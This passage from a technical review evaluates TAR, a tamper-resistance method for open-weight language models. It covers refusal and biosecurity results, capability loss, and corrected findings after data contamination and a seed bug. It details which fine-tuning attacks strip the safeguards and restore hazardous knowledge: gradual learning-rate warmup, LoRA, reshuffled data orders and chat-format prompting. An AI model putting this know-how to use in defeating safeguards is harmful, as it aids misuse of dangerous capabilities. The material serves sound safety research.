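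The suite of attacks is also narrow. All five learning rates lie within the range that TAR trained against, and no attack uses low-rank adaptation, which was the most effective attack on the biosecurity safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues publish only the average over the five attacks, so it is unclear how well the most effective one worked.

The researchers scored each attacked model on HarmBench and compared TAR with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three other defences, using models that the creators of those defences had trained:

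- Representation Rerouting trains the model so that its activations on harmful inputs become perpendicular to the original model's activations. Its main purpose is to stop jailbreaks.
- R2D2 trains the model against GCG, an automated method that searches for text that will make a model comply when added to a harmful request.
- RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. Unlike the other two, it is meant to protect refusals against harmful fine-tuning.

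### Results

| Model | Base model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before attack | Average attack success after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| Representation Rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |

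After fine-tuning, TAR has the lowest attack success rate, at 63.9%, but this is only 8.6 points below the original model's rate. Fine-tuning raised the original model's rate by 57.8 points, from 14.7% to 72.5%. TAR's final rate is 49.2 points above the original model's 14.7%, so TAR prevented about 15% of the increase. In biosecurity, the comparable share was 78%.

The rate for TAR rises by only 32.5 points during the attacks, but this overstates the improvement because most of the difference comes from TAR's higher starting rate.

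The comparison with R2D2 and RepNoise is weak evidence about which method is better, because those models started from different models than TAR did, Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B. Differences in the original models' abilities and safety training could easily account for gaps of 10 to 15 points. Representation Rerouting, which starts from the same model as TAR, was by far the best defence before fine-tuning and the worst afterwards, so resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of resistance to tampering.

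TAR's advantage is larger in the paper's text than in its table. In the text, TAR's rate rises only to 61.7%, while the rates for the original model, Representation Rerouting and R2D2 rise above 77%, which would make TAR more than 15 points better than the original model. In the table, the rates are 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the original model, a gap of 8.6 points. The text may contain figures from an earlier set of runs. The table is probably the safer source, since it appears twice with the same post-attack scores.

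### Why near-perfect training gave a weak defence

Refusals won almost every comparison during the simulated attacks, but the finished model complied with almost two-thirds of the test prompts. The test attacks used new text and about three to five times as many updates as the simulated ones. HarmBench's jailbreak prompts are also designed to get around refusals, and TAR did not train against jailbreaks.

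The loss may be part of the problem. It compares the probability of a refusal with that of one particular harmful answer, but a model can phrase a harmful answer in an enormous number of ways. Each phrasing could be less probable than the refusal while all of them together are far more probable. The model would then do well on the loss but still usually comply with harmful requests.

Refusals may also be harder to protect than a safeguard that removes knowledge. To restore hazardous knowledge, an attacker has to get the model to produce correct expert-level answers. A model with a refusal safeguard can still write the harmful answer, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. The TAR experiments don't separate this explanation from the lighter training, so a longer run with a larger tamper-resistance weight might make refusals more durable, though it might also reduce the model's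 general ability further.

### More compliance before any attack

The TAR model's attack success rate before fine-tuning is 31.4%, more than double the original model's 14.7% and the highest in the table. This matters because many people who misuse an open-weight model will never fine-tune it, since they can use an ordinary jailbreak prompt.

If HarmBench represents all misuse, TAR makes the model 16.7 percentage points more likely to comply with misusers who don't fine-tune it first and 8.6 points less likely to comply with those who do. By this rough calculation, TAR lowers total compliance only if more than about 66% of misusers fine-tune the model.

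Tamirisa and colleagues reply that they prioritized reducing compliance after tampering over reducing it before an attack. They suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as Representation Rerouting to improve both scores. The biosecurity ablation gives this idea some support, since Random Mapping greatly lowered forget accuracy before an attack.

The refusal results are less encouraging than those for biosecurity, where Random Mapping's forget accuracy hardly changed during the second stage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's initial refusal safeguard was reasonably good, but it got worse at some point between the start of TAR training and the final model. A stronger initial safeguard might erode in the same way.

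One possible cause is that, as in biosecurity, the objective does not directly reward safe behaviour at the released weights. Another is the extra 100 steps of instruction tuning, since Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals. The attack success rate before those 100 steps would help to distinguish between these causes, but Tamirisa and colleagues do not report it.

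### Independent measurements

The closest thing to a replication also found that TAR helps a little against these attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, retrained TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using code copied from the original project and ran the same five attacks. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which uses a different scale from HarmBench. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model complies and how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The TAR model averaged 0.717 and the undefended model 0.760.

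The benefit remained small when the attacker could search for good settings. For each type of fine-tuning attack, the attacker tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that did not reduce the model's general ability by more than 10%. TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had no effect on Llama-3-8B, the version without instruction training, or on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

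Hossain and colleagues report that a TAR model released by Tamirisa and colleagues still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. They don't specify whether this was the refusal model or one of the models trained to withhold hazardous knowledge. The model was also badly impaired before any attack, scoring about 18% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The result is therefore weak evidence that TAR's refusal training works.

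*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a rival defence called PATCHER, reports a less favourable result. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. The researchers fine-tuned each defended model on three harmful datasets and measured attack success on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, attacks succeeded more often against TAR (72.1% to 97.0%) than against a baseline trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, a dataset that TAR's creators had used in their own test, the success rates were 76.7% to 97.0% for TAR and 25.2% to 76.1% for the baseline.

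These figures come from researchers with a competing method, and TAR's settings were developed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model five times larger with thorough refusal training. The figures are therefore better evidence that TAR's refusal recipe transfers poorly than that it fails on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PATCHER's design does address TAR's weakness before an attack. Its loss rewards safe answers at both the attacked weights and the released ones, so training directly encourages the model to keep refusing for people who never fine-tune it.

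## What TAR costs the model, and whether it removes knowledge

TAR lowers the model's accuracy on general multiple-choice questions by about 11 points on average, and it harms performance far more on tasks that require a written answer. The hazardous knowledge seems to stay largely in the weights. TAR appears to work mainly by causing most harmful fine-tuning to break the model, so the attacker can't use the knowledge that remains.

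### Retain accuracy

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each restricted field. Each model lost some retain accuracy, which is its score on MMLU questions outside that field.

| Restricted field | No safeguard | TAR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 7.5 |

The mean loss is 10.6 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing and the cybersecurity model about 17%. None of the four methods that don't simulate attacks lowered the score by more than 2.3 points in any field.

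The fields may differ because write-ups of hacking puzzles, which are full of code and commands, have less in common with MMLU's subjects than biology and chemistry passages do. The loss weight doesn't explain the difference, because biosecurity and cybersecurity used the same weight and chemistry used a lower one.

The retain accuracy score leaves out the subjects closest to the restricted field, where the damage is probably greatest, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge of ordinary biology the biosecurity model has lost.

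### The price of a higher loss weight

The defender can trade general ability against protection by changing the weight of the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues compared two weights for biosecurity.

| Weight | Retain accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy before attack | Average forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
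| 4.0 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Raising the weight from 1.0 to 4.0 lowers forget accuracy after attack by 4.7 points and retain accuracy by 7.8 points. The caption of the paper's table gives the drop in forget accuracy as "nearly 10.0%", which doesn't match the table's figures. The caption may be left over from the September 2024 version, where full TAR scored 31.3% after attack. A drop from 39.9% to that score would have been 8.6 points.

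The lower weight, 1.0, seems to offer a much better trade-off. It lowers retain accuracy by 4.8 points and forget accuracy after attack by 30.6 points, which is 67% of the gap between the undefended model and guessing. The higher weight, 4.0, closes 78% of that gap but lowers retain accuracy by another 7.8 points. Tamirisa and colleagues nevertheless chose 4.0 for their main results. It might be the better choice if it helps most against the strongest attacks, but this can't be checked because they published only averages for 1.0. Two settings also aren't enough to show where increasing the weight starts to bring smaller gains.

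The effect of the second stage, the simulated attacks, on retain accuracy seems to depend on the weight. The ablations suggest that Random Mapping lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, to 59.7%, and that the simulated attacks at a weight of 4.0 lower it by another 5. The model trained at a weight of 1.0 also started from Random Mapping but reached 62.5%, so the second stage must have recovered some of the accuracy lost in the first.

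This is plausible because the retain loss keeps training the model on ordinary text for all 750 outer steps. At a weight of 4.0, the tamper-resistance loss apparently does more damage than the retain loss repairs. A defender might therefore undo more of the damage from Random Mapping with further training on ordinary text. Each of these scores seems to come from a single trained model, though, so a difference of 3 points is only modest evidence.

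### Abilities that multiple-choice questions miss

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the general ability of these models only with MMLU. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, later tested the public biosecurity model on seven benchmarks, using the version that Tamirisa and colleagues had retrained on cleaned data. Before any attack, it scored 28.1% on the biosecurity questions, the same as in the final version of the TAR paper.

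| Benchmark | Task | No safeguard | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| BBH | 23 kinds of reasoning problem | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA | True and informative answers | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

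The model lost about a sixth of its MMLU score but almost all of its score in school mathematics. According to Qi and colleagues, this is because it often writes nonsense. When they asked how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs, it began with a few sensible words and then produced a jumble of word fragments and bits of code.

MMLU can't detect this problem because researchers score it by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D at one position, so the model never has to write a sentence. To solve a mathematics problem, the model must write dozens of coherent tokens in a row. If it had a 1% chance of becoming incoherent at each token, only about 37% of its 100-token answers would stay coherent (0.99¹⁰⁰), while about 99% of its one-letter answers would be unaffected.

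Even these scores overstate what a user would get from the TAR model, because no single way of prompting it would produce all of them. Qi and colleagues ran the tests with and without a special marker that normally opens a text, and kept the better result for each benchmark. With the marker, the TAR model scored 0.1% on GSM8K, 0.2% on BBH and 0% on HumanEval. Without it, the model's MT-Bench score fell to 2.3. Adding or removing the marker changed the undefended model's scores by about 6 percentage points at most.

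TAR also made the model worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that they were harmless. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

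The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, and the TAR model's had a perplexity of 16.4. With other prompt formats, the TAR model's perplexity rose to between 45 and 92. Perplexity is a crude measure, because a model that endlessly repeats one word has low perplexity, but the published examples leave little doubt that the TAR model's answers were degraded. Asked to define enzymes, it produced fragments of several languages and then repeated the number 1. The scrambling had evidently spread from the hazardous passages to the whole subject.

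The biosecurity safeguard also unintentionally weakened refusals. The share of harmful instructions that the model followed rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench, which has 450 instructions, and from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI, which has 330. This is probably because nothing in the training objective for hazardous knowledge rewards refusing, so training partly eroded that behavior.

Tamirisa and colleagues write in their abstract that TAR preserves benign capabilities. That claim is reasonable for an 11-point loss on MMLU, but not for a model that can no longer do school arithmetic. No developer could release this model as a general assistant. The chemistry and cybersecurity models, and a biosecurity model trained at the lower weight, may have kept more of their abilities, but nobody has published these tests for them.

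### Fine-tuning for an honest purpose

People download open-weight models partly to adapt them to their own needs, so a safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would remove much of the benefit. To test whether TAR models can still learn from fine-tuning, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on economics texts, then gave them MMLU's high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions.

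| Safeguard | Economics accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| Chemistry | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics, and the changes in forget accuracy are small enough to be noise, so TAR allows some harmless fine-tuning. Whether the models learned as well as an undefended one would have is less clear, because the researchers don't report the undefended model's economics scores. Some of the 5-point gain could come from repairing damage done by TAR.

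The economics fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated attacks. At that rate, test attacks with cell-biology text had restored biosecurity accuracy to 60% or more, so it is reassuring that economics text doesn't seem to restore it. But many people would fine-tune at a higher rate, closer to the ones that TAR trains the model to resist, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at those rates.

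### Erasure or obstruction

An attacked TAR model's poor performance on hazardous questions has two possible explanations. TAR may have erased the knowledge, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model again. Or the knowledge may still be in the weights, but TAR makes fine-tuning on hazardous text break the model. Both explanations predict low forget accuracy, but their other predictions differ.

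| Observation | Prediction if TAR erases | Prediction if TAR obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| General ability after a failed attack | Close to its level at release | Very low |
| Effect of the learning rate and similar settings | Small, since the knowledge has to come from the text | Large enough to decide the outcome |
| Stable fine-tuning on harmless text | Restores little | Can restore the knowledge |
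| Attack on a model that still has some of the knowledge | Score stays the same or rises | Score can fall |

The evidence favours obstruction on all four.

General ability does collapse under attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps forget accuracy low after an attack, retain accuracy is low as well. In their preliminary experiments, many of the older methods left models with high retain accuracy after an attack. They don't give figures for this, but their entropy measurements also suggest a general collapse. The model's predictions stayed almost uniform for about the first 200 steps of a long biosecurity attack. If the model had lost only its knowledge of biology, it could still predict which words tend to follow one another in English, and its predictions would be far from uniform.

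An attack's success also depends heavily on its settings. Standard attacks that fine-tuned the model on cell-biology text left biosecurity accuracy at chance, but attacks with a lower learning rate or low-rank adaptation restored most of the lost accuracy using the same passages and number of steps. A lower learning rate should teach a model less new material, so the successful attacks must have recovered mostly what the model already knew.

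The most direct evidence in the TAR paper comes from the model trained without Random Mapping. It clearly had some of the knowledge when released, yet test attacks, which mostly trained it on more biology, lowered its biosecurity score from 47.3% to an average of 35.5%. The same test attacks raised the average score of every other method tested, so the drop came from the earlier training against simulated attacks, which made fine-tuning harm the model's performance on biology.

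Qi and colleagues tested the remaining prediction by fine-tuning the full TAR model for 1,000 steps on only the harmless biology-related passages that the defender wanted to preserve. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, then lowered it. The model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered.

The model probably didn't learn many of the answers from the biology passages, since the defender had used text from the same collection throughout TAR training without raising the score. Results in other fields are stronger evidence that the model already had the knowledge. With some settings and random seeds, fine-tuning the biosecurity model on biology text also restored its accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which the safeguard had evidently lowered as a side effect. The model can't have learned cybersecurity from biology passages.

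TAR may still erase some knowledge. The recovered scores mostly stop short of the original 70.5%, and the economics texts restored almost nothing. Sondej and colleagues' idea, that simulated attacks expose harmful parts of the network so the defender can erase them, could still be partly right. But most of the knowledge that WMDP measures seems to survive.

### How the obstruction works

Qi and colleagues also found that, with standard settings, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model. When they instead raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

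The loss may be so steep around the released weights that even one step of ordinary size goes too far. The size of the gradient probably doesn't fully explain this, because the attacks used AdamW. This optimiser divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so on the first step every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. When the learning rate increases over 100 steps, the first step uses only a hundredth of its full value. Overshooting would therefore explain why both this gradual increase and a low constant learning rate work for the attacker.

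A safeguard can also obstruct fine-tuning in the opposite way, by making the loss very flat. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, study this approach. They use the word "plateau" for a region around the released weights where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. If an attacker moves the weights a short distance ρ straight downhill, the loss L falls by about

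ρ · ‖∇L(θ)‖

where ‖∇L(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient. With ρ = 0.1, a gradient of length 2 lets the loss fall by 0.2, and a gradient of length 0.01 lets it fall by only 0.001. Their method, BECON, trains the model to keep this drop small.

BECON is also designed to raise the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss. For plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, the attacker's remaining excess loss is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/κ at each step. If κ is 100, at most 0.7% of it remains after 500 steps. If κ is 10,000, up to 95% may remain after 500 steps, and it takes about 50,000 steps to guarantee that at most 0.7% remains. These percentages are upper limits, so the attacker may do better. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that a high condition number is not enough and that the gradient must also be small.

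They assume a loss that curves upwards everywhere, like the bowl in the earlier one-parameter example, so their mathematics can show only that BECON delays harmful fine-tuning. In their experiments, they fine-tuned a BECON version of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1% of malicious prompts after five passes through the data and to 52.5% after 100. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

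TAR's loss plateau seems to differ from the plateau Nguyen and colleagues want, where the loss is flat at the start of the attack. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's loss is extremely steep there, and that the attacker's loss becomes high and flat only after the first steps have damaged the model. Analyses of flat regions therefore don't apply directly to TAR, and an attacker would need a different remedy for each kind of plateau. Smaller steps help against a steep start but would further slow progress across a flat region.

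In another experiment, they removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with NPO, an ordinary unlearning method, and then tried to restore it by fine-tuning. Three passes through the attack data raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 51%. When they added BECON's two terms to the unlearning, accuracy stayed at 26%. Those terms are meant only to reshape the loss near the released weights and don't target the knowledge itself. A model can therefore resist relearning for a while even if the defender has done nothing more to remove its knowledge, so resistance alone is poor evidence of erasure.

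### Who bears the cost of the collapse

Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the collapse after an attack is acceptable because the defender doesn't need the attacked model to work, and it is up to the attacker to preserve its abilities. This is right for any single attack, since a model that can't write a sentence can't help anyone build a weapon. Hossain and colleagues similarly exclude attacks that greatly reduce general ability, because a badly damaged model can get a high harmfulness score without being of practical use.

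The argument is weaker if the attacker can try again, because they can easily notice a collapse and infer that their settings were wrong. Since the knowledge is still in the weights, the attacker only needs a way to keep training stable, and anyone who finds one can share it with everyone who has downloaded the model. If TAR had erased the knowledge, the attacker would have to find hazardous text and train the model on it.

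TAR can also cause problems for honest users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn them to make sure that their fine-tuning data contain no text from the restricted field, because otherwise the model may perform poorly. The researchers acknowledge that this requirement could make TAR harder to use in practice.

The restriction extends beyond hazardous topics, because the biology text labeled hazardous in TAR's training was largely ordinary cell biology. A hospital or a university laboratory that fine-tuned the biosecurity model on its own research papers could easily break it. If its engineers raised the learning rate gradually, a common practice, they might avoid the collapse but unknowingly restore the hazardous knowledge.

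## Corrected results and independent tests of durability

In September 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they reduced this to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, they found hazardous text in data that should have contained none, and an outside team removed the safeguards from the public biosecurity model by repeating some of the original attacks. The outside team's results led Tamirisa and colleagues to a fault in the data-loading code that had made the original tests too easy for TAR to pass.

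### The September 2024 claims

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues released their code and first models on 7 August 2024, according to the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024). The September version of the paper describes 28 test attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. In its threat model, a reasonable budget for an attacker was 1,000 to 5,000 steps, which is two to ten times the 500 steps in the final version.

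After these attacks, the biosecurity model's forget accuracy averaged 31.3%, about 6 points above guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous papers they had kept out of training.

The TAR paper disclosed that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) broke the safeguard, and it acknowledged that TAR was not yet robust to attacks of this kind. Its abstract, however, claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps without mentioning this exception.

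### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues published their tests in December 2024. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Peter Henderson, who had led the work on MLAC. They stayed within TAR's threat model by using only fine-tuning, and they tested only the public biosecurity models. Most of their results are for a model that TAR's creators had retrained on cleaned data in October.

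Their simplest test changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the attacker's examples. They ran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each, using the original project's code. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, used the cell-biology passages that TAR had trained the model not to learn from, and updated all the weights with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Attack | Forget accuracy in the TAR paper | Best of five runs |
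|---|---|---|
| 32 examples per batch | Near guessing | Over 60% |
| 64 examples per batch | About 45% | Over 60% |
| 64 examples per batch, learning rate raised over the first 30 steps | Near guessing | Over 60% |

The undefended model scores about 70%, so each attack came close to removing the safeguard completely in at least one of its five runs. The figures in the TAR paper all fell within the range of the new runs, so they were plausible, but each was only one outcome of an attack whose outcomes vary widely. The comparison isn't exact because the published figures probably came from the model before retraining, though this doesn't affect the variation between the five runs.

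The TAR paper had tested an attack that gradually increased the learning rate over 30 steps, and this attack sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues then extended the increase to 100 steps and lowered the rate afterwards, which made the attack much more stable and consistently successful. A defender who had tested the 30-step increase might reasonably have assumed that they had covered this type of attack.

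The TAR project used its own code to run the attacks. When Qi and colleagues ran them with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to train language models, the attacks were generally more stable and more successful. The group also confirmed that LoRA largely breaks the safeguard.

RepNoise, the rival defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards noise, also gave results that depended on the order of the training data. Its original tests had shuffling turned off, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. With shuffling turned on, at two of the learning rates, the most harmful of five runs was about as harmful as an attacked model without the defence.

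### Changing the format of the questions

The original TAR model had a more basic weakness that appeared without any fine-tuning. When asked WMDP's biosecurity questions in plain text, it scored close to 25%, the level of guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format, which users would normally use, its accuracy rose above 45%.

The researchers also had to change how they scored the answers. In the chat format, the model often began with something other than an answer letter, so the usual method of comparing the four letters' probabilities did not reliably show which option it chose. They had GPT-4o read the full answers and identify the option chosen, and human readers did the same. Both methods gave scores above 45%.

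This result undermines the original claim more directly than a successful attack does. The model had appeared to lack the restricted knowledge, but anyone could get much of it by asking in the usual way.

### Hazardous text in the instruction data

The likely cause was a mistake in TAR's training data. TAR uses ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities, including the Magpie-Align instructions and answers. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that the Magpie-Align data contained a significant amount of the kind of text the model was supposed to forget.

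The two parts of the training objective therefore conflicted. One trained the model to be uncertain about biology passages, while the other rewarded it for answering biology questions well when they were posed as instructions. A model can satisfy both by becoming uncertain only when biology appears as plain text. That would explain why the safeguard disappeared in the chat format, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

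Tamirisa and colleagues removed the contaminating text and retrained their models with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues describe this retraining as independent of their work. They confirmed that the chat format no longer raised the biosecurity score, and also measured other differences between the two models.

| Measure | No safeguard | Original TAR model | Retrained TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
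| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful instructions followed (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Retraining made the model's answers about harmless biology much less fluent, as one would expect if the contaminating text had been protecting its general knowledge of biology. The same mistake probably caused both the original model's fairly good answers to harmless questions and its leak of restricted knowledge.

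The retrained model also became better at reasoning, programming and refusing harmful instructions, which is harder to explain. Removing the conflict between the two parts of the objective may have made training less destructive. But there is only one model of each kind, so the improvements could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

### The fault in the data order

The other mistake affected how the researchers measured durability. A data loader uses a random seed to shuffle the training examples before dividing them into batches. After Qi and colleagues reported that results changed with the order of the examples, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a component of the Hugging Face software had used a default seed instead of the ones they had set. As a result, their test attacks used only orders that had also appeared in the simulated attacks used for training.

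This inflates durability because TAR adjusts the starting weights to resist its own simulated attacks. If these attacks repeat the same batches in the same order, the defender can find weights that resist that particular sequence. For example, the update from the first batch might move the model into a region of high loss, while the update from a different first batch would not.

A test attack with the same examples, order and batch size would then start by repeating fine-tuning steps that the defender had already trained the model to resist. It could fail even if attacks using most other orders would have succeeded. A real attacker has no reason to use one of the defender's orders and is very unlikely to pick one by chance, because thousands of passages can be shuffled in so many ways.

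The fault could also hide the problem from anyone who looked for it. If the software ignored a new seed, a researcher who repeated an attack with that seed would get the same order again. The results would agree closely, which would look like evidence of a reliable defence.

Repeated data orders can't explain all of TAR's durability. The simulated attacks in training never used the hazardous papers reserved for testing, so test attacks with those papers couldn't repeat an order from training. In the corrected final version, two 500-step attacks with these papers still left biosecurity accuracy at about 24%. That version doesn't include the 5,000-step attacks, so it has no corrected result for attacks of that length.

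### The narrower claim

The next table compares average biosecurity scores after the September 2024 attacks with those after the final version's 26 attacks of 500 steps each.

| Method | September 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Max Entropy | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| Min Posterior | 57.2% | 66.0% |

TAR's lead over RMU in these averages grew from 26.4 to 29.7 points after the corrections, because RMU's score rose more than TAR's. But the columns aren't directly comparable, because the final suite uses different attacks, most of them half as long as before. The columns don't show this change in length, which is the most important one.

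The results are less favourable beyond 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model with five different data orders. In all five runs the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for the first 500 steps, but the runs then diverged, which is consistent with what the Princeton and Google team had found at 1,000 steps.

The researchers thus seem to have set the 500-step limit at the point where the defence becomes unreliable, and they lowered the threat model's example of a reasonable budget to match. They were right to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, but the new budget shouldn't be taken as an independent estimate of how many steps attackers can run. A few months earlier, the same researchers had put that number at 1,000 to 5,000.

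Within 500 steps, the evidence for the narrower claim is fairly good for many attacks. For 18 of the 26, the average over three runs stayed below 31%. If two of the runs scored 24%, which is typical of a failed attack, the third can't have exceeded 45%. So very probably none of those 54 runs restored most of the knowledge. The other eight attacks restored much more.

A master's thesis at MIT supports the finding that TAR's results vary. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. She found that models trained with TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from some initialisations and fail from others. She considers this a critical security risk because a single success is enough for someone to misuse the model.

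### Why the worst run matters more than the mean

Suppose an attacker runs the same attack five times and gets forget accuracies of 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% and 65%. The mean of 33% makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the attacker can keep the model that scored 65%. The attacker can easily identify that model because the WMDP questions are public, and can publish its weights so that nobody else has to run the attack.

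If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per run | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% |

An attack that fails four times out of five will probably succeed at least once in five runs. Randomness in the result mostly increases the number of runs an attacker needs, and reduces the danger less than it may seem to.

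By the same formula, a few failed runs prove little. An attack with a 63% chance of success would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a 45% chance would fail five times in a row about as often. Three seeds per attack are much better than one, but they can't rule out that a particular attack usually works. The 54 failed runs together are stronger evidence, provided the 18 attacks are similar enough to count as repeats of one another.

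Averaging over seeds can also hide differences between runs. In the final version, attacks with a repeatedly resetting learning rate left TAR's average biosecurity accuracy at 52% to 53%. Perhaps every run restored about half of the lost accuracy, or perhaps two of three runs reached 65% and the third stayed near 25%, which would also average about 52%. An attacker would learn very different things from these two cases, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

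The mean is still useful for judging how well a defence prevents the accidental removal of safeguards. Qi and colleagues distinguish the security problem of a determined attacker from the safety problem of an ordinary user who removes a safeguard by accident. The ordinary user usually fine-tunes the model once and doesn't select the most dangerous result, so the typical run matters. A defence that fails against attackers could still reduce accidents, though its creators would need to test it for that purpose.

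### Two later test suites

Two groups have since built general frameworks for testing tamper resistance and included TAR in their tests. They measured different things, and neither result simply shows that TAR is durable or that it isn't.

Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of attack to test refusals in 21 models, but did not test hazardous knowledge. For the public TAR model they examined, the most effective attack reached a harmfulness score of about 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TAR model's score was lower but still high, and each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

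Some of the reduction may reflect the TAR model's poor general ability, since a model that writes badly gets a lower harmfulness score even when it complies. The 10% limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because the limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack. The TAR model's MMLU-Pro score was already far below the undefended model's at that point. About 8 points of that gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

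In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested whether TAR could resist a weaker attack. They limited the attack to 64 steps, the length of TAR's own simulated attacks, and made only 2% of the attacker's data harmful. Under this attack, tuning the settings of another project's implementation of TAR lowered the harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, no version they tried kept the score below 0.82. TAR may therefore offer some protection to people whose fine-tuning data contain a little harmful text, but it does almost nothing to preserve refusals against a deliberate attacker.

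Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, did measure hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps with four attacks adapted from the TAR paper, and tested each model every 100 steps. They combined the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Here t is the point reached in the attack and T is the end of the attack. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability(t) is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests. The published scores are all below 1, so the formula apparently counts the whole attack as one unit of time. Because safety and capability are multiplied, a model has to be safe and capable at the same moment to score well.

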